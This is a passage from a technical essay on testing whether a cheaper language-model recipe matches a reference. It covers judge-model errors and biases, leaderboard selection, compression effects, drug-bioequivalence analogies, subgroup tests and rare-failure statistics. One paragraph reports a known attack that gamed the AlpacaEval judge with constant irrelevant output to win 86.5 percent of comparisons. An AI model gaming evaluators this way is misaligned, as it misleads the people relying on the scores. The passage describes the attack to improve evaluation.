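The last column assumes unlimited data, so a larger study would only estimate the judge's win rate more precisely, without correcting the judge's errors. For example, a candidate that wins 48 percent of 3,000 comparisons passes with a margin of 5 points. But if the judge is right 75 percent of the time, the 90 percent interval for how often people prefer the candidate runs from 43 to 49 percent. The candidate then fails because the interval extends below 45 percent.

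An accuracy of 75 percent is realistic. The five judges in Lukassen and colleagues (2026) picked the answer labeled as better on 72 to 80 percent of a varied set of user questions, though some of those labels may be wrong. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, which agreed with experts on 79 to 85 percent of the pairs in a standard benchmark, excluding pairs the experts called ties. The best of them agreed with the labels on 96 percent of a set of questions with objectively correct answers, so a judge's accuracy on one kind of question is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

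Random errors by the judge make differences between models harder to detect. A developer who wants to show that a new model is better therefore has a reason to find a good judge, but one who wants to show that two models are equivalent benefits from the errors. That developer should at least check that the judge can tell apart two models with a known difference.

In practice, judges also make more errors in one direction than in the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the general formula,

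$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

where $q_1$ is the judge's accuracy when people prefer the candidate and $q_0$ its accuracy when they prefer the other model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimated both from human labels. In one comparison, with GPT-5.2 as the judge, $q_1$ was 0.64 and $q_0$ was 0.50. With those values the win rate can only lie between 50 and 64 percent, whatever people prefer. A true tie appears as 57 percent, and the difference between a true 40 percent and a true 60 percent shrinks from 20 points to 2.8.

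A developer who knows the two accuracies can solve the formula for $\theta$, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. But dividing by $q_0+q_1-1$ also widens the confidence interval, sevenfold when $q_0+q_1=1.14$. *Efficient Inference* found these intervals too wide to be of much use. Better methods that also use some human labels gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide on average. Those still cannot fit between 45 and 55 percent, so the developer would need many more human labels.

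Judges tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) took majority votes among repeated verdicts from the same model. Predictions that assumed independent errors missed the votes' actual accuracy by about 8 points on one benchmark and 9 on another.

### Length, style and authorship

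Judges also reward things that have little to do with quality. If a candidate's answers are slightly worse but longer, a judge that favors long answers may rate the two models as equal.

In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74 percent of the comparisons that had a winner, although it was about 13 words longer on average. Some of those wins may have been deserved, since a longer summary can include more. The researchers then had every model rewrite its summaries until they were close to a tenth of the article's length. The longer summary still won 57 percent of the time, although it was now about one word longer on average.

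Whether a judge prefers longer or shorter answers depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other. Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models tended to prefer the padded answer, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter one. All five judges from 2026 in Lukassen and colleagues' study penalized padding when it was added to the better answer. Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers and a single set of instructions, and found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. A developer therefore cannot assume a standard correction for length and has to measure the preference of the specific judge being used.

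The best-known correction comes from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024). AlpacaEval is a benchmark on which a version of GPT-4 compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the verdict from the prompt, the model and the difference in length, then estimates what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), this raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and a leaderboard based on human votes from 0.93 to 0.98. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) could still move one model's corrected win rate between 23 and 29 percent by telling the model to write longer or shorter answers. The correction can also go too far, because a longer answer is sometimes better. When Soumik cut answers off partway, all five judges correctly preferred the complete version at least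 88 percent of the time.

Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. When shown the same content as plain prose and with headings and bullet points, four of the five judges chose the formatted version 73 to 97 percent of the time. Two people who rated 30 of those pairs chose it 57 percent of the time. The human sample is small, but the gap is wide. Tone also affects verdicts, and the judges from 2026 are no better in this respect than those from 2024. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, rewriting an answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone still changed many verdicts, although the rewriting may also have made some answers less clear.

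Whether judges favor their own answers is less certain, since a strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better. To account for this, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used pairs of answers that two other models had scored as nearly equal in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. Many of the 20 models they tested still favored their own answers, and stronger models were often no less biased. Having the judge compare accuracy, clarity and other qualities separately reduced the bias by 31.5 percent on average.

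*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) had models judge selections instead of prose, which removes writing style as a clue. The judges' preference for their own selections disappeared when they did not know whose selection they were judging. It came back when a label called the selection the judge's own, even if the label was false. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that an answer's style influences self-preference. Together, these results suggest that judges may mostly be responding to a familiar style. That is still a problem for a recipe such as RLAIF if the same model labels the training data and later judges the result.

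A judge can give bad answers a high win rate. In an extreme case, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 percent on AlpacaEval with a program that returned the same irrelevant text for every prompt. The length correction raised the win rate from 76.9 percent because the text was short. The judge was a GPT-4 model from 2023, so the numbers do not carry over to current judges, but anyone who reports a win rate should also read some of the answers.

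### The imitation models of 2023

Human judges can be wrong in the same way. In early 2023, several groups tried a cheaper recipe, training small open models on ChatGPT's outputs, and reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested that claim.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" describes models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters that were trained to imitate ChatGPT. The training text was up to 150 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), drawn from tens of thousands of ChatGPT conversations and answers that people had posted online or gathered for research. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70 percent of them as equal or better. Two evenly matched models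 could produce this result. If raters call 40 percent of pairs equal and split the rest evenly, 70 percent are "equal or better" and the win rate is 50 percent.

The researchers were surprised by how good the models looked, so they ran tests with answer keys. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, ChatGPT got 31 percent right. Imitation training lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 percent to 15, and the 7-billion-parameter model's from 17 to 10. Tests of general knowledge and coding showed little or no improvement, and adding more imitation data did not help.

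The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the starting model also did so 13 percent of the time and the imitation model 81 percent. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83 percent of the time. GPT-4 rated the tone as authoritative in 57 percent of the starting model's answers and 98 percent of the imitation model's. When asked how one reinforcement learning method improves on another, the imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong.

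Using 255,000 prompts instead of 255 would not have fixed this. It would only have measured the raters' preference more precisely. The raters were crowd workers without specialist knowledge or much time, and they could not see the factual errors, so their preference was the wrong measure for a claim about factual accuracy. GPT-4, as a judge, showed the same trends. Natural Questions, which has an answer key, showed a gap of 16 points, and raters who checked the facts might have found it too.

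The recipe did improve the models in some ways. The imitation models produced less toxic text than their starting models, and 6,000 examples aimed at Natural Questions raised the larger model's score on that benchmark from 20 to 27 percent. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation works well if the starting model is already strong and the developer mainly wants to change how it answers. People claimed parity in overall quality, but a claim limited to tone and format might have held up.

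### Level with a third model

Developers often compare the candidate and the reference with an older baseline instead of with each other. If both have a win rate of 50 percent against the baseline, it seems to follow that they are level. It does not, even with a perfect judge. Suppose that the judge scores answers out of 5 and the baseline always gets 3:

| | Score on half the prompts | Score on the other half | Win rate against the baseline |
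|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| Reference | 5 | 2 | 50% |

The reference beats the candidate on every prompt.

Real judges can also be inconsistent, preferring answer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) looked for such cycles among 20 models on AlpacaEval. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, preferences were inconsistent on 4 to 8 percent of prompts. This happened most often when the three models being compared were about equally good, which is the situation in a claim of parity. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure was above 20 percent for every group of models.

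These cycles mostly cancel out in the averages. The researchers found no three models that beat one another in a circle overall, but found smaller inconsistencies. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied when compared directly, yet GPT-4 Turbo won 72 percent of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o won 68 percent. When the researchers used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, only a fifth kept the same rank throughout.

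Cycles may now be rarer. Zarei and colleagues found them in at most 1.7 percent of the triples for which the judge gave consistent verdicts in both orders. In some settings, though, fewer than a fifth of the triples met that condition. The remedy in either case is to have the judge compare the candidate directly with the reference.

### The best of many scores

Public leaderboards also have a selection problem. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. The site turns these votes into model ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had tested many versions privately and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

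To see how much this could raise a score, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. On Arena's scale, a 17-point gap corresponds to a win rate of about 52 percent. Arena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped and the gap was noise, but a company can still benefit from noise by publishing only its higher score. Arena estimated the advantage from 50 private tests at about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and said that it fades as new votes come in. Neither side is neutral, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models.

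As of April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still lets companies test several versions of a model privately. It now marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until enough people have voted after its release, which removes the part of the score that was due to luck.

A developer who wants to show equivalence can make the same mistake without a leaderboard. Suppose 20 versions of a cheaper recipe all have a true win rate of 45 percent, exactly 5 points below even and so right at the edge of a 5-point margin. Each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. The developer should pick the version first and then compare it with the reference on new prompts.

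### What a win rate can support

Win rates are still useful when the claim is that users will like the cheaper model as much as the reference model, because users' votes measure that directly. An answer key can't replace those votes, because many requests, such as those for advice or a speech, have no single correct answer.

Win rates can also reveal faults that nobody was looking for. Someone who reads two answers side by side may notice that one model has started to ignore the second half of a question, which a benchmark would miss unless its makers had thought to test for it. Singh and colleagues credit Arena with this advantage because its users bring new and open-ended questions every day. If a candidate matches the reference on every planned endpoint but wins only 35 percent of comparisons, the developer has missed something and should read the answers that lost. A result far from 50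 percent is therefore often more informative than one close to it.

Verdicts from a language model are also cheap. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues paid, 1,000 verdicts from a model released in 2026 cost between $0.31 and $7.28. A study with a 5-point margin needs about 1,080 comparisons if the models are truly tied. Judging each comparison in both orders takes 2,160 verdicts, which would cost at most about $16. The 27,000 comparisons needed for a 1-point margin would cost less than $400. The money saved on verdicts could pay for human labels to check the judge.

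A careful developer might then report: "On 3,000 questions from our customers, support staff who did not know which model wrote which answer preferred the candidate's 49 percent of the time (90 percent interval 47.5 to 50.5), within the 5-point margin we fixed in advance." This supports a claim that the staff like the two models' answers to such questions about equally. Correctness and refusal of dangerous requests are separate endpoints with their own margins.

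## Does a match on average hold for each prompt and each group of users?

If support staff prefer the candidate's answers to the reference model's 49 percent of the time, the two models are close on average across the questions tested. But each customer asks only a few of those questions. Some customers may get worse answers from the candidate every time, while others get better ones that keep the average near 50 percent.

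### Answers that change while the score does not

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues compressed language models in six ways and counted the answers that flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right (*Accuracy is Not All You Need*, 2024). Across seven benchmarks, accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the original model's, but as many as 13.6 percent of the answers flipped. Harder tasks produced more flips. Two of the methods flipped 12 to 30 percent of the answers to grade-school mathematics problems, but only 2 to 4 percent of the answers to trivia questions.

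The gains and losses nearly cancel out because a model is usually less sure of its wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes them more easily. Without this difference, random damage should destroy more right answers than it creates, because most options on a multiple-choice question are wrong. In a 4-bit version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, 5.0 percent of the right answers and 13.2 percent of the wrong ones changed. Suppose the original had answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The compressed model loses 30 of those. It also changes 53 of the 400 wrong answers, and if 40 percent of these become right, it gains 21. Accuracy falls by only 0.9 points, although 51 answers have switched between right and wrong.

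In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) found a similar result in a small Qwen3 model. Storing its weights in 8 bits instead of 16 changed 5.0 percent of its answers but only moved its accuracy from 49.6 to 49.5 percent. A 6-bit copy scored 49.8 percent, yet 15.8 percent of its answers differed from the 8-bit copy's. These counts include changes from one wrong answer to another, which Dutta and colleagues exclude.

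Whether flips matter depends on who is using the model. If 8 percent of answers flip, a company that has checked the reference's answers to its 500 most common questions would have to recheck all 500 to find the 40 that changed, even if half of those had improved. A new customer has no old answers to compare. Dutta and colleagues argue that flips are also a sign of worse writing, because GPT-4 gave lower scores in two-turn conversations to the models with many flips. But heavier compression could cause both, so this is weak evidence that flips themselves do harm. Dutta and colleagues also recommend reporting KL divergence, but *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) found that total variation distance tracks the number of changed choices more closely.

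### When groups move in opposite directions

Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, compared ten models with five compressed versions of each on 13 tests of social bias. In a test of multi-turn conversations, 21 percent of responses changed between biased and unbiased even where the overall bias score did not change significantly. That figure may be too high, because the language model that judged the conversations falsely flagged many changes on some of the other tests. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes that needs no judge, the figure was 13 to 14 percent.

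BBQ also records which group each question is about. Across all the compressed models, biased answers about short people fell by 1.1 points and biased answers about men rose by 1.6. In the compressed versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, the changes were −10.3 and +7 points. The largest changes for any single compressed model were −14.1 points for short people and +18.6 for men. The paper's results show that these two changes came from different models, although its introduction attributes them to the same one. They are also the extremes of many comparisons, so they are probably exaggerated by chance.

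Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, give enough detail to show how much an average can depend on its weights. They used only BBQ questions that do not contain enough information to answer, so that "unknown" is always right, and counted how often a model chose the stereotyped answer instead. These are the results for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini before and after they deleted half of its weights with a method called Wanda:

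| Topic | Questions | Stereotyped answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 1,840 | 30.1% | 22.4% |
| Gender identity | 2,836 | 14.8% | 17.3% |
| Race and ethnicity | 3,440 | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Religion | 600 | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| Socioeconomic status | 3,432 | 10.8% | 12.5% |
| Average, each topic counted equally | | 14.9% | 14.4% |
| Average, each question counted equally | 12,148 | 13.8% | 14.5% |

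The pruned model is slightly less biased on the average the paper reports, which weights topics equally, but slightly more biased when questions are weighted equally. Either change would fall within a 1-point margin, yet stereotyped answers about race rose by more than a third.

A group can also consist of questions that need the same kind of answer. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) used BBQ questions, some with enough information to answer and some without. Compressing a small model, SmolLM2 1.7B, cut its biased answers by 15.1 points while its accuracy barely changed, from 43.3 to 42.9 percent. The compressed model answered "unknown" more often. This raised its accuracy on the unanswerable questions by 11.3 points, so its accuracy on the answerable ones must have fallen by almost 12. Someone who asks mostly answerable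 questions would find it much worse than the original.

Paxton and colleagues also asked every question in five wordings. Biased answers changed in the same direction under all five wordings for only 14 of their 50 compressed models. A developer who tests a group with a single wording may therefore get a result that another wording would reverse.

### Prescribing a drug and switching to it

Drug statisticians have argued about the same problem since 1990. According to Schall and Endrenyi's *Bioequivalence* (2010), Anderson and Hauck pointed out that average bioequivalence does not show whether an individual patient can safely change products. They called two products equally prescribable if a doctor can start a new patient on either one, and switchable if a patient who already takes one can change to the other.

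The FDA responded with its 2001 guidance, which described two alternatives to the average criterion. Population bioequivalence concerns prescribability. It compares the averages and also the total variation in blood levels, both between people and between doses. Individual bioequivalence concerns switchability, and its criterion is

$$\frac{(\mu_T-\mu_R)^2+\sigma_D^2+(\sigma_{WT}^2-\sigma_{WR}^2)}{\sigma_{WR}^2}\;\le\;\theta_I$$

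Here $\mu_T$ and $\mu_R$ are the average blood levels of the new product and the reference, on the logarithmic scale. The term $\sigma_D^2$ is the subject-by-formulation interaction, which measures how much the difference between the products varies from person to person. The variances $\sigma_{WT}^2$ and $\sigma_{WR}^2$ measure how much one person's level varies between repeated doses of the same product.

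The formula compares two distances. If a person takes the new product once and the reference once, the expected squared difference between the levels is $(\mu_T-\mu_R)^2+\sigma_D^2+\sigma_{WT}^2+\sigma_{WR}^2$. If the person takes the reference twice, it is $2\sigma_{WR}^2$. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by $\sigma_{WR}^2$ gives the criterion, which is zero for identical products. For drugs that vary little from dose to dose, the FDA replaced the denominator with 0.04 so that the test would not become impossibly strict. It set the limit by adding allowances for the three terms:

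$$\theta_I=\frac{(\ln 1.25)^2+0.03+0.02}{0.04}\approx 2.49$$

The allowance of 0.03 for the interaction is generous. With an interaction that large, about a fifth of patients would have an average ratio outside 80 to 125 percent even if the two products had the same average.

### The same criterion for prompts

For language models, prompts replace people, and sampling another answer to the same prompt replaces a repeat dose. The interaction becomes a prompt-by-model interaction, which measures how much the score difference between the models varies from prompt to prompt.

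Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 10, and the reference's scores on any one prompt have a variance of 1. Here are four candidates:

| Candidate | Squared mean difference | Interaction | Difference in variance | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A matches the reference on every prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B is 1 point better on half the prompts and 1 point worse on the rest | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
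| C is like B, but scores the same every time it answers a given prompt | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| D is 1 point worse on every prompt | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Candidates A, B and C all have the same average as the reference. The individual criterion separates A from B, as Anderson and Hauck wanted, but it gives C a perfect result because C's consistency cancels out its interaction. It also gives B and D the same value, although D is worse everywhere. A developer should therefore report the three terms separately. The ratio is undefined if the reference either always refuses or always complies on each request, because its variance is then zero.

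To estimate the interaction, the developer has to sample several answers to each prompt. Otherwise, random variation in the answers looks like a difference between the models. If the reference is right 90 percent of the time on every question, two runs of it will disagree on

$$2\times 0.9\times 0.1=18\%$$

of the questions. A flip rate of 18 percent between the candidate and the reference would then be no evidence of a difference. (Dutta and colleagues avoided this on multiple-choice questions by always taking the option to which the model gave the highest probability.)

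With $k$ answers per prompt from each model, the developer calculates the difference in average score on each prompt, takes the variance of those differences, and subtracts the part that is due to sampling:

$$\hat\sigma_D^2=\mathrm{Var}(\text{differences})-\frac{\sigma_{WT}^2+\sigma_{WR}^2}{k}$$

With ten answers per prompt, the variance of the differences for candidate B would be about 1.2, of which 0.2 is sampling noise. With one answer per prompt, the variance would be about 3, of which 2 is noise, but the developer could not tell how much of it was noise.

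### Why regulators gave it up

The FDA dropped individual bioequivalence from its guidance in 2003. *Narrow Therapeutic Index Drugs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agency's May 2026 guidance confirms it does not currently use the method. Supporters of the method had a reasonable case. *Individual bioequivalence revisited*, for example, counts the ability to detect an important interaction as one of the method's advantages. Only some of the objections to the method apply to language models.

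The main objection was that nobody could find patients harmed by the old approach. *PhRMA perspective on population and individual bioequivalence* (2000), a literature review by the drug industry, found no clinical evidence that would justify the extra burden. Schall and Endrenyi likewise reported that no published case showed a drug passing the average test and then failing patients. Later evidence mostly supports this objection. In a study described by Liu and colleagues, 49 people with epilepsy took branded lamotrigine and two generics, and the researchers detected no interaction.

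This objection is much weaker for models. Generic tablets contain the same molecule as the original, which is a good reason to expect only a small interaction. We have no similar reason to expect this of a new alignment recipe. Even quantization, which only rounds the weights, can change one in seven answers on a test while barely changing the total score.

Another objection was cost, because each volunteer had to take both products twice. *Population and Individual Bioequivalence* analyzed 28 data sets from studies of 12 to 96 people and found that the three criteria gave inconsistent results and that the estimated interaction was sensitive to the size of the study. A model developer can sample ten answers from each model to each of 1,000 prompts without recruiting anyone. Scoring these 20,000 answers will usually cost more than producing them.

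Liu and colleagues also criticize the composite formula because its terms can offset one another, as happened with candidate C. This problem is just as serious for models, but reporting the terms separately solves it.

Senn (2001), in *Statistical issues in bioequivalance*, saw no reason to require proof that patients can switch from an original drug to its generic. Regulators approve a drug if new patients can take it with acceptable benefits and risks, and they don't require proof that patients can switch to a new drug from every rival. Suppose that 80 percent of patients do well on the original, 80 percent on the generic, and 72 percent on both. A patient who does well on the original then has a 90 percent chance of doing well on the generic, compared with 80 percent for a new patient. If doctors can try both products, 88 percent of patients will find one that works. The patients at risk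 are those who lose a product that suits them, so Senn suggested forbidding insurers to force a switch.

I find this persuasive for a developer who offers a cheaper model alongside the reference, because users who dislike the cheaper model can keep using the reference. If the developer instead replaces the reference in an existing product, users lose that choice. The claim of equivalence then has to cover switching, and the developer should measure the interaction or keep the old model available.

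### A match that depends on who asks

The same amount of interaction between model and prompt can affect users very differently. If the candidate's gains and losses are scattered over unrelated prompts, most people will get some of each, but if the losses are concentrated in one topic or language, the same people will repeatedly get worse responses.

Suppose the candidate wins 70 percent of comparisons on coding prompts and loses 70 percent on medical ones. With a share $s$ of coding prompts in the test, its win rate is

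$$W=0.7s+0.3(1-s)=0.3+0.4s$$

Suppose the candidate wins 70 percent of comparisons on coding prompts and 30 percent on medical prompts. A test split evenly between the two gives an average of 50 percent. With a margin of 5 points and enough data, the candidate passes the equivalence test whenever coding makes up between 37.5 and 62.5 percent of the prompts. But a clinic that sends only medical prompts gets the worse answer in 70 percent of comparisons, whatever the test's mix was. Senn made the same point about generic drugs. If a generic suits some patients better and others worse than the original, the two match on average only for the population in the study.

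Topic is the easiest grouping to test because it is usually clear from the prompt. Language and dialect matter because a cheaper recipe may draw its training prompts mostly from standard English, or use an AI labeler that misreads other dialects. Vulnerable users, such as children or people in a mental health crisis, may be too rare in a random sample to affect the average. Conversation length can also matter. A Qwen model lost 75 percent of its refusals in multi-turn scenarios after Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou compressed its cache.

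Much of the evidence on compression and bias has little bearing on these groups of users. Hua and colleagues tested only English, and BBQ's groups are the people in the questions, who may have nothing in common with the people asking them. The *NOLLI* puzzle benchmark compared English with Korean, but only within each model. A claim of parity requires comparing the candidate with the reference in each language, to see whether an existing gap between languages has grown.

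Suppose the reference refuses 95 percent of harmful requests in English and 85 percent in Swahili, while the candidate refuses 95 percent in English and 70 percent in Swahili. The candidate then complies with twice as many harmful requests in Swahili as the reference does. If one request in twenty is in Swahili, the overall refusal rate is 94.5 percent for the reference and 93.75 percent for the candidate, a difference of only 0.75 percentage points.

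### The strength that nobody tested

Wellbutrin XL is a slow-release tablet of the antidepressant bupropion. In 2006 the FDA approved a generic version, Budeprion XL, which Impax made and Teva sold. The FDA based its approval of the 300 mg tablet on a comparison of the 150 mg tablets. According to *TE review*, an earlier FDA account of the decision, the 300 mg strength was not tested because higher doses could cause seizures. FDA's *Bupropion Hydrochloride Extended-Release 300 mg Bioequivalence Studies* explains that the agency approved five generic versions this way, following its guidance at the time.

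In the first half of 2007 the FDA received 85 reports about Budeprion, Teva's generic version of Wellbutrin XL, mostly from patients for whom the drug had stopped working after they switched from the brand. Citeline's *Teva's generic Wellbutrin XL equivalence validated* reports that the agency reviewed the generic and reaffirmed that it was equivalent. But Budeprion released the drug through a matrix and Wellbutrin through a membrane, and The Medical Letter reported that an independent laboratory found the matrix released more of the drug in the first four hours.

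The FDA eventually tested the 300 mg tablets itself, in a 2010 trial with 24 healthy volunteers. The tablets did not release the drug comparably to the brand, and the companies withdrew them in 2012 (BioCentury, *Budeprion XL bupropion regulatory update*, 2012). The withdrawal did not affect their 150 mg tablets. Gaffney (2014) reported in *FDA Formally Withdraws Approval for Second Generic Version of Popular Antidepressant* that Watson's 300 mg version was also not equivalent.

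This does not contradict Schall and Endrenyi, since no study had shown that the 300 mg tablets were bioequivalent. The mistake was to extend a result from one strength to another. A developer who tests a recipe in English and claims parity in every language is extrapolating further, because the two strengths at least contained the same drug and came from the same manufacturer.

### What it costs to test ten groups

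The most direct solution is to run a separate equivalence test in each group and require the candidate to pass them all. As with several endpoints, this needs no correction for multiple tests, but it does need more data. For a 90 percent chance of passing in all ten groups, a truly equivalent candidate needs a chance of about 99 percent in each. The table shows how many comparisons that takes, with the usual test of the overall win rate in the first row:

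| Requirement | Comparisons per group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The overall win rate is within 5 points of even | 108 | 1,080 |
| Every group is within 10 points | 440 | 4,400 |
| Every group is within 5 points | 1,770 | 17,700 |

These numbers assume independent comparisons and an exact tie in every group. If the candidate's true win rate is 49 percent in every group, the number in the last row rises to about 24,400. At the highest price that Lukassen and colleagues paid for a judge model from 2026, judging 17,700 pairs in both orders would cost less than $260. Human experts would need almost 1,500 hours at five minutes per pair, and the developer would have to find experts in every language.

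The middle row sets a tighter limit for the average and a looser one, the worst-group margin, that no group may exceed. With 4,400 comparisons, the developer has a good chance of showing that the overall win rate is within 2.5 points of even and that no group's win rate is more than 10 points from even. A 10-point loss might be acceptable for requests to write poems, but hardly for people who ask about drug doses.

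The developer must not treat the lowest observed win rate as the true worst case. If the models are tied in all ten groups, with 440 comparisons in each, the lowest result will typically be about 46 percent by chance alone. The developer also must not claim equivalence for only the groups that happen to pass, and the same rule applies to endpoints.

Partial pooling makes better use of small groups by combining each group's result with the overall average. Let $y_g$ be the win rate in group $g$, $SE$ its standard error, $\bar y$ the overall win rate, and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the true win rates across groups. The pooled estimate is

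$$\hat\theta_g=w\,y_g+(1-w)\,\bar y,\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+SE^2}$$

Suppose a group has 100 comparisons, a win rate of 40 percent, and a standard error of about 5 points. If the overall win rate is 50 percent and $\tau$ is 3 points, then $w$ is 0.26 and the pooled estimate is 47.4 percent. The 90 percent interval narrows from 32–48 percent to about 43–52 percent.

The extra precision comes from assuming that this group resembles the others, and that assumption failed for the 300 mg tablets. If the group's true win rate is 40 percent, pooling hides most of the problem. I would use pooling to decide which small groups need more data, but not as proof that any one of them is equivalent. With 1,000 comparisons in the group, $w$ rises to 0.78 and the assumption matters much less.

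### Choosing the groups

The developer should define the groups before comparing the models, using only information available before either model answers, such as the prompt's language or the number of turns so far. "Prompts that the candidate answers poorly" would not qualify as a group, because the developer would have to look at the results to find them.

The developer can start choosing groups by looking at where the recipe saved money. If it uses half as many training prompts, the groups should include the languages and topics that lost the most. If an AI labeler replaced people, the groups should include dialects and subjects on which that labeler often disagrees with people. The developer should then add groups for whom a mistake would be especially harmful, even if they are small. A random sample of 10,000 conversations might contain only 20 with someone in crisis, so the developer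 has to collect such cases separately, with help from clinicians. In the overall average, each group should still count in proportion to its share of real use.

Translated prompts are useful for comparing languages because the content stays the same, but they don't show what speakers of each language ask. A study needs both translated prompts and prompts written by those speakers. It should also test only a few groups, since each additional group requires more data and makes it harder for an equivalent candidate to pass. Combinations of groups, such as elderly Spanish speakers with medical questions, quickly become too small to test.

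The developer should also look at the prompts on which the models differ most, since they may reveal a group that the list missed. The FDA's 2001 guidance gives a similar reason for keeping volunteers with unusual results, because such a person might represent a small part of the population for whom the products do differ. Giving the volunteer repeated doses helps to distinguish a real difference from the effect of a faulty tablet. Similarly, the developer can sample new answers to the 50 prompts with the largest differences. If the differences persist and many of those prompts are, say, questions from teenagers, the next study should include teenagers as a group and use new prompts to test for a difference in that group.

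## Can rare and severe failures be compared?

The worst failures may be too rare to show up in a test, and rechecking the prompts on which two models differ most helps only with differences that have already shown up. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure happens 2,500 times a day, yet a test of 10,000 prompts has a 99 percent chance of missing it. Comparing the models' whole output distributions would not help much, because such rare answers hardly affect the usual measures of distance between distributions.

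### Two clean records

If a model fails on a share $p$ of prompts, the chance that it gets through $n$ of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5 percent when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so a clean record on $n$ prompts gives a 95 percent upper limit of about $3/n$ on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 prompts without a failure, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000.

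If neither model fails on 10,000 test prompts, this shows that their failure rates differ by less than about 0.03 percentage points, but one rate could still be many times the other. Suppose the reference fails once in a million prompts and the candidate once in 10,000. There is a 36 percent chance that neither will fail during the test, but over ten million requests the reference will fail about 10 times and the candidate about 1,000 times.

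Prompts on which neither model fails cannot put an upper limit on the ratio of the candidate's failure rate to the reference's, however many there are. If both models answer the same number of prompts and the candidate fails twice as often, each failure has a two in three chance of being the candidate's. The chance that every failure is the reference's is then 1 in 9 if there are two failures and 1 in 27 if there are three. A study therefore needs at least three failures to reject a doubling at the 5 percent level, and if there are only three, all must be the reference's.

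In a real example, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing (*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*). Two thousand answers each from the original and fine-tuned models typically contain no failures. It took a few hundred thousand answers to establish that fine-tuning had made the failure rarer.

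### How many failures are enough

If the two models truly fail equally often, a study has an 80 percent chance of showing that the candidate's rate is less than $m$ times the reference's when each model has failed about

$$x = \frac{2\,(1.645+0.84)^2}{(\ln m)^2}$$

times. To rule out a doubling, $x$ is 26. To rule out a rise of a quarter, it is about 250. The table converts these into prompts. It also gives the approximate cost of having a language model judge the answers in the first case, at the prices that Lukassen and colleagues paid.

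| Reference's failure rate | Prompts per model to rule out a doubling | Cost of judging both models | Prompts per model to rule out a 25% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,600 | $2 to $38 | 25,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 260,000 | $160 to $3,800 | 2.5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 26 million | $16,000 to $380,000 | 250 million |

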